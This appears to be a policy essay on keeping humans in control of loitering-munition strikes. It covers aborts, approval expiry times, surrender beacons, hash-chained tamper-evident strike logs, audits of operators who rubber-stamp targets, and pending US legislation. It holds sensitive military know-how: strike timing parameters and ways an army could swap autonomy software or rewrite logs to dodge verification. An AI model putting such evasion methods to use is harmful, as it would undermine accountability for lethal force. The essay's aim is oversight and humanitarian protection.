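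A mistaken abort is less serious with a loitering munition than with a missile. A missile that the crew steers into a field is lost, but a loitering munition can climb, circle and try again if the battery allows. Its operators can therefore abort more readily when they are merely unsure. The crew should need a new approval before the next attempt, as Reaper crews do after an abort before release.

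#### A second confirmation near impact

An abort function gives the operator only a veto over the last part of the flight. A second confirmation would require the operator to approve the strike again about 15 seconds before impact, when the drone is 250 metres away and a raised arm is about three pixels thick. If the operator did not answer within ten seconds, the drone would break off.

*Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) proposes a similar scheme, in which an autonomous weapon should keep generating coded keys for a specific target until it has neutralised the target or aborted the attack. If a person surrenders, the weapon should keep tracking them but not attack. The weapon generates and processes the keys itself, so using the scheme for human confirmation would require an operator to send each one.

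Requiring a second confirmation may protect people less than it seems to, because an operator who approved the strike 45 seconds ago is likely to press the key again out of habit. It would also prevent a drone from striking after losing its link in the last part of the flight, which armies developed terminal guidance to make possible. Crews facing heavy jamming would regard the requirement as a ban on their best weapon.

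#### An expiry time

An expiry time on each approval gives armies more flexibility. The approval would last a fixed number of seconds, and a drone that had not struck by then would have to turn away unless an operator renewed the approval. An early precedent is the 1907 Hague convention on submarine contact mines, cited by the ICRC, which required certain mines to become harmless once their user lost control of them. Unanchored mines had to do so within an hour.

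For a strike on a person, 30 seconds might be a sensible limit. At 20 metres a second, a drone could lock on from 600 metres and fly the rest of the way on its own, which covers the TFL-1's range and the distance in the Ukrainian trials. The one-kilometre average that CSIS reports would take 50 seconds, so the crew would have to keep the link for longer, renew the approval on the way, fly a faster drone, or find another weapon. The limit would not apply to strikes on vehicles.

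The limit would also cap the period in which a surrender comes too late. For a drone that can home on its own from two kilometres, that period would fall from 100 seconds to 30. Thirty seconds is still far longer than the fraction of a second a rifle bullet takes, and some people would be killed after raising their hands. An army that wanted fewer such deaths could set the limit at 15 seconds, but its drones would then have to lock on from within 300 metres. Early software could recognise targets only from about that distance, so crews have worked with this restriction before.

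The two measures work best together. While the link holds, the drone would request the second confirmation, since answering takes the crew almost no effort. If the link has failed, the drone would continue only until the approval expires. A crew might switch off its own transmitter to avoid the request, but it would lose the drone's video and the ability to abort, and the approval would still last only 30 seconds.

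Approval should also lapse when the drone loses sight of the person. If one person runs into a barn and another runs out ten seconds later, the tracking software may not be able to tell them apart, and the operator approved a strike only on the first. Even with an automatic cut-off, an operator with a live picture would still have to watch it, because in the ICRC's view a self-deactivation mechanism does not by itself mean that the user has taken all feasible precautions.

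#### Surrender by radio

*Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) proposes shortening R from the surrendering soldier's side. Soldiers who wanted to surrender would send a text message or switch on a radio beacon, and a neutral communications channel would pass the signal to the enemy's weapon systems. If a beacon cut the time to notice from four seconds to one, the nine dangerous seconds would become six. The benefit would be larger when the camera picture is too poor to show raised hands. But soldiers would need to be conscious, have a working beacon and have some trust in the enemy. Fighters could also use false signals to stop attacks, a danger that the paper acknowledges may need new laws.

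Drone software that could recognise a surrender and hold fire by itself would help after the link failed, but it would have to interpret the same unclear picture without an operator's help.

#### Where an aborted drone goes

A drone that aborts or runs out of time still carries a live warhead. The Reaper crew in Thompson's account needs a patch of ground where the missile can land safely, and the farm drone needs one too. The farmhouse is 300 metres from the track. If the operator has to look for an empty field after seeing the raised hands, the search becomes part of R, and a five-second search would lengthen the dangerous period from nine seconds to fourteen. The operator or the software should choose the field before the dive begins. If the link has already failed, the drone should be able to fly there and disarm itself without further command.

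## Proving afterwards that a person approved a strike

Suppose the strike on the farm goes ahead, and the dead soldier's government says that the drone selected him as a target without human approval. The army replies that an operator approved the strike. The wound and the wreckage in the trench can't settle the argument, because they would look the same whether or not a person had approved the strike.

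### Why inspecting the drone does not help

A drone that waits for approval can have the same camera, computer and warhead as one that does not. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) warned in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that the change to full autonomy "could be as simple as throwing a (software) switch". An army could show inspectors a drone that waits for an operator, then load different software. Gubrud and Altmann wrote the paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics that wants a ban on autonomous weapons.

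Reading the code would not help much either. *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (Gubrud, 2014) points out that even well-documented software is hard to interpret, and that a state could obscure or encrypt it. A vehicle with neither a cockpit nor a radio link probably works without an operator, but the presence of a link does not prove that anyone used it. Outsiders never established whether Samsung's sentry gun had an autonomous mode, even though it stood in one place for years.

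Gubrud and Altmann concluded that a treaty should verify strikes instead of weapons. The army would record each approval in a form it could not secretly change later, and would produce the record if someone had good reason to suspect that no operator was involved.

### What to record

| Item | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Code numbers of the operator and commander | Who answers for the strike |
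| Time of each step, from nomination to impact | Whether approval came before the dive, and how long the review took |
| The pictures as they appeared on the operator's screen | What the operator could have noticed |
| The software's label, and when it appeared | Whether the operator answered before seeing it |
| The operator's answers and decision, including refusals | Whether the operator ever says no |
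| Any abort, and whether the drone received it | Whether someone tried to stop the strike |
| State of the radio link | Until when the operator could watch and intervene |
| Software version and settings | Whether the approval step was switched on |

The pictures in the record have to come from the operator's own screen. Two video feeds were available before the Kabul strike, and a record containing only the clearer one would make the people watching look more careless than they were. The record also has to include refusals, which are easy to overlook because no strike follows. Without them, nobody can calculate how often operators refuse.

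Recording the reviews would take little storage. At two megabits a second, a 45-second review takes up about 11 megabytes, so 500 reviews a day would need less than six gigabytes.

In 2013, Gubrud and Altmann proposed that a camera film the operator's hands on the controls together with the screen. The operator and the commander would each have to keep a physical key containing their identity code, and the weapon would not work without the keys. Such film would be weaker evidence now, because AI can generate convincing video.

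### Making later changes visible

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, which is 64 characters long for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same code, changing one pixel of a video gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file that matches a given code.

In a hash chain, each entry in a log also contains the code of the entry before it:

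code of entry *n* = hash(entry *n*, code of entry *n* − 1)

The console then signs each entry with a secret key stored in a chip. Anyone with the matching public key can check that this console signed exactly this entry.

Here is a log of the farm strike, for an army that uses two operators, lets each approval last 30 seconds and asks for another confirmation close to impact. The codes are invented and shortened to four characters.

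| | Time | Entry | Previous code | New code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 06:14:00 | Software version 4.2 nominates a person. Link good | 0000 | a41f |
| 2 | 06:14:27 | Operators 17 and 22 both answer "lawful target" before the label appears | a41f | 9c07 |
| 3 | 06:14:45 | Both approve. Code of the 45-second video: 6d15 | 9c07 | e2b8 |
| 4 | 06:14:47 | Drone dives | e2b8 | 51d3 |
| 5 | 06:15:12 | Operator 17 renews the approval | 51d3 | 7fa0 |
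| 6 | 06:15:32 | Operator 17 confirms again, 15 seconds before impact | 7fa0 | c66e |
| 7 | 06:15:47 | Picture ends at impact. Link good throughout, no abort sent | c66e | d90c |

Suppose an officer later decides that 45 seconds looks hasty and moves the first entry's time back to 06:12:00. Its code changes to, say, 3b92, but the second entry still contains a41f. The officer can hide the mismatch only by recalculating all seven codes and signing the entries again, which changes the last code from d90c.

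That exposes the change only if someone outside the army already has d90c. A state that controls the console and its secret key can rewrite the whole chain, so having an outsider keep a copy of the last code matters more than the cryptography. The chain also doesn't reveal entries that were false from the start. If a programmer made the console record approvals that nobody gave, the codes would still match.

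### The 2013 proposal and what followed

Under Gubrud and Altmann's scheme, a treaty organisation holds the outside copy of each hash. For each strike, the state keeps the data from just before the command up to the command itself. A "glass box", so called because anyone can examine its hardware and software, records the hash of that data with a time stamp. Inspectors visit periodically to download the hashes and time stamps and check that nobody has tampered with the boxes. The organisation never holds the video. If a dispute arises, the state produces its record, and the organisation checks that it matches the hash.

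A second glass box, on the weapon, records when the weapon fires. The console sends its hash and time stamp to the weapon, so the records in both boxes should identify the same console and show that the command came before the shot. This makes it harder to invent an approval afterwards, because the forger would need to have prepared it before the weapon fired. The comparison requires accurate clocks, but ordinary quartz ones are good enough. They drift by a second or two a day, so clocks set at launch will still agree to within a tenth of a second half an hour later, even if the enemy jams satellite timing.

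The scheme suits an armed vehicle that fires a missile and returns to base. A loitering munition destroys its own box when it strikes, and Gubrud and Altmann have the console send its message just after the strike, when jamming may block it. An army could fix the jamming problem by putting the hash in the approval message, which has to reach the drone anyway, and programming the drone not to dive without the hash.

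Their rule was broader than human confirmation, requiring a person to choose every target, including objects, except in last-moment defence against incoming projectiles. It also required commanders to judge without relying on the software's assessment or on processed data, a standard few modern drone cameras could meet.

The two returned to the idea in 2014, during the first UN expert meeting on autonomous weapons, and admitted that it had attracted little attention. They added that inspectors might also check a quota of randomly chosen records, so that a state could not predict which strikes it would have to account for. They expected these checks, together with site inspections and ordinary intelligence gathering, to deter cheating. Nobody appears to have tried the scheme on a real weapon since.

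That expectation was too optimistic. It was based on the view that a state would struggle to hide the testing a militarily potent autonomous weapon needs. That may be true of a large combat aircraft, but the reported Ukrainian trial near Bakhmut used ten quadcopters. The scheme also needs a treaty organisation, and in November 2026 states could not agree even to negotiate a treaty. An army could still adopt the sealed log on its own and lodge its codes with an ally or a court.

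### A button press is not a judgment

An intact log with an outside copy is good evidence that someone used operator 17's key at 06:14:45, after the console had displayed a particular video for 45 seconds. It is weaker evidence that this person was operator 17, because soldiers lend each other keys. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove a command came from a particular person. No log can establish that the operator was looking at the screen, let alone that they considered what it showed.

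A reliable log would have shown how long the Israeli officers using Lavender spent on each target. To assess whether they were judging the targets in that time, an auditor would need to look across hundreds of decisions for patterns that careful operators would be unlikely to produce.

Review times are the simplest place to start, but the auditor should look at all of them and not just the average. If ten reviews take two minutes each and ninety take three seconds, the average is about 15 seconds, which hides how short most of them were. Times that shrink through a shift, or are the same for a clear picture and a blurred one, are warning signs. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision, with waivers for commanders and an exclusion for urgent defence. If Congress adopted it, an auditor should look for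 approvals bunched just above five seconds, a sign that operators were waiting for the button to unlock.

An auditor can learn little from refusal rates alone, because a careless operator can refuse as often as a careful one. Comparing the decisions of two operators who reviewed the same people independently is much more informative. If 50 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, two careless operators who each refuse 50 people at random will both refuse the same person only two or three times. Two careful operators who each catch 40 of the wrong nominations will both refuse about 32 people if their mistakes are independent. The auditor can see this difference without knowing which nominations were wrong. But agreement can also come from a shared prejudice, such as a habit of approving every man of military age.

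Planted false targets, which the army would already be using to keep operators alert, are the most direct test because the right answer is known. If one nomination in ten is planted, an operator who reviews 200 people in a shift sees 20 false targets. An operator who catches 90 percent of them will wrongly approve six or more in only about one shift in 90, while an operator who catches half will do so in 98 shifts out of 100. If six wrong approvals counts as failing, five or six out of 500 careful operators would still fail by bad luck in any one shift, so a commander should retest those who fail before drawing conclusions.

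This evidence can show that a unit's approvals in a given month were probably worthless, which is more than investigators usually learn, but it can't show whether the operator judged properly in a particular strike.

### What Congress would make the Pentagon record

Both the HALO Act and the Senate committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would require records. Under the HALO Act, these would have to include target selection data, decision logic and the actions of operators, including the accountable commander, in enough detail to review compliance after the strike. The act also covers semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to recommend or engage targets, so the requirement would apply to a drone that uses AI this way but waits for approval.

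According to Liang's summary, the committee's bill requires records of target selection data and logic. The committee took substantial portions of its text from Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026). Kelly's bill uses almost the same words as the HALO Act and also covers "human operator actions". Those three words are the most important in the clause because, without them, the Pentagon could comply by recording why the software picked someone and leave out what the operator did.

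The HALO Act goes further on security by requiring officials to verify, before the armed forces field a weapon, that it provides "secure logging to enable traceability". But the review that includes this check would exempt semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode. Drones that depend entirely on an operator's approval would therefore have to keep records, but nobody would have to verify before fielding that their logging was secure. Another exception, which might cover software like Lavender, removes the record-keeping duty from systems whose sole purpose is to identify potential targets.

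Both the HALO Act and the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which supplied most of the committee's text, require "anti-tamper mechanisms". Engineers normally use that term for measures that stop an enemy from altering or copying a weapon, and neither bill clearly deals with an army editing its own logs. The HALO Act requires that Pentagon staff with the necessary clearance be able to audit a weapon's technology and data sources, but it does not extend that access to courts, allies or the families of the dead.

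Each text would also create a central repository of incidents, but a rubber-stamped strike that hits its intended target is not an incident. A few hundred three-second approvals would therefore go unrecorded there unless one went visibly wrong. The HALO Act does say testing "may include" checks on whether operators have enough time and can reject a recommendation. Changing "may" to "shall" would be an easy way to improve the bill by requiring those checks.

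These duties may not become law. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. Liang describes the House committee's text as sparer and more deferential to the Pentagon. A Senate vote to open debate on the committee's bill failed on 14 July by 50 votes to 46 because it needed 60, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026) still compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's version.

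### Secrets, capture and blame

Armies will say that these records would reveal how they fight. Gubrud and Altmann reply that outsiders would hold only hashes, and that a thief would get "only strings of gibberish". But the time stamps beside the hashes would show when each console approved strikes and how often. An army can avoid this by sending out the latest hash of its log every hour, whether or not there have been any strikes, though this gives someone up to an hour to rewrite the newest entries.

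The enemy may also capture consoles from crews near the front. Each console can encrypt its log entries so that only a headquarters far behind the lines can read them, and send copies back whenever it has a connection. Recording code numbers instead of names protects the operators, whom Russian forces already hunt in Ukraine.

A drone that costs a few hundred dollars and blows itself up doesn't need an expensive recorder, because nearly everything in the table of items exists at the operator's end. The drone needs to carry only the approval code. If the link fails, the log loses the rest of the flight, but nobody was in control then anyway. The code might survive the explosion. Ukrainian investigators recovered readable software from the drone that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, so the other side could sometimes find evidence of an approval on a memory chip in the wreckage.

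The hardest objection is that the army would be investigating itself. A seal can show that a record was altered, but it cannot force anyone to produce the record, and an army can always say that shelling destroyed the server. Investigators could treat a strike as unapproved if an outside copy of the code exists and the army cannot produce the matching record. This rule would pose little risk to an army that kept two copies of its records in different places. If a government refused to accept the rule, its critics would have some reason for suspicion, but the refusal would not prove anything.

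Records matter even when an army does not want to share them. The log of the 2007 Apache attack near Baghdad contains both the crew's report that two men were surrendering and the legal advice that they could not. The public learned of both through a leak. Without the log, the only account would have been the crew's. The HALO Act would protect staff who report violations to oversight officials, but not those who leak to the press.

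Operators may reasonably fear that a log will make them the easiest people to blame, because it records their mistakes to the second but contains much less about whoever bought the software. The army can correct this by also recording the commander's part, including how many nominations an hour the unit had to process and whether anyone overrode a refusal. It could also keep results from planted test clips out of disciplinary files unless an operator was plainly not looking, since operators who expect punishment for every missed clip will learn to recognise the clips. If an operator tried to abort but the link was dead, the log may be the only proof of the attempt.
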